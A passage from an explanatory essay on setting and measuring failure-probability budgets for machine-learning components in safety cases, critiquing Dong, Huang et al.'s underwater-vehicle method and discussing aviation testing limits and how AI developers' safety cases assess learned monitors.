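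*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang et al., 2021) derives component targets in a similar way. Its main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. Experts first list ways each part could deviate from its purpose, such as the detector sending a wrong value to the route planner. Engineers trace each deviation to its consequences, such as coming too close to a pipeline, and build fault trees from these chains. They then try different failure probabilities for the components until the top-level risk is tolerable and each component's share is achievable.

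To do this, Dong and colleagues need a tolerable risk for the whole vehicle. They suggest basing it on the performance of human divers and remote operators of underwater robots. But data on how often these people fail are scarce, so the paper sets no numeric target for the vehicle, and its fault tree gives none for the classifier. Dong and colleagues urge the industry to start collecting the data.

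The second half of their method estimates the classifier's error rate. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the classifier is wrong in each, and weights those estimates by how often such inputs occur in use. This rate is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so engineers would have to separate out the dangerous errors and divide their share by the violation rate to get a miss rate.

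In a simple test with points in a square, the classifier was wrong on 1.8% of test points, but the method estimated an error rate of 0.489%, with an upper limit of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. That limit is surprisingly tight, because the paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 0.9% from the reported variance, unless the reported variance is really a standard deviation.

A more serious problem for safety is that the method labels cells without labelled data by a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier consistently misses violations in such a cell, the method counts those misses as correct, even though they could use up the whole failure budget. Dong and colleagues recognise that trusting the majority vote is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions, and they suggest paying people to label more cases.

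### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some safety engineers object to assigning software any failure probability, because a given input either triggers a fault or doesn't. Dong and colleagues reply that the randomness comes from the inputs. If engineers know how often each kind of input occurs in use, the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong is a well-defined probability. This is a good answer in principle, but the probability is only as reliable as the evidence about future inputs.

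A practical objection is that testers can't confirm the lowest error rates, as Butler and Finelli argued about conventional software, but how much this matters depends on the budget. Suppose a learned component on an aircraft has to act once every 100 flight hours, with no second barrier. The limit for major failures, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, allows a miss rate of 10⁻³, which testers can support by testing the component on about 3,000 violations. The limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹, would require about 30 million. The aviation committee's cap at level C therefore restricts machine learning to uses where a measured error rate could be useful evidence.

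Even an unreliable total can help engineers compare risks, provided they check what it depends on most. The stopped-car calculation showed that the crowded scenes needed more data, although its crash rate was too uncertain to support approval. A regulator who saw only the final figure could not tell whether it came from a good detector or from the assumption that misses are independent.

The safety cases that frontier AI developers published in 2026 do not appear to set numeric failure budgets for learned monitors. They tend to report how often a monitor catches test cases and to argue in words that the remaining risk is low.
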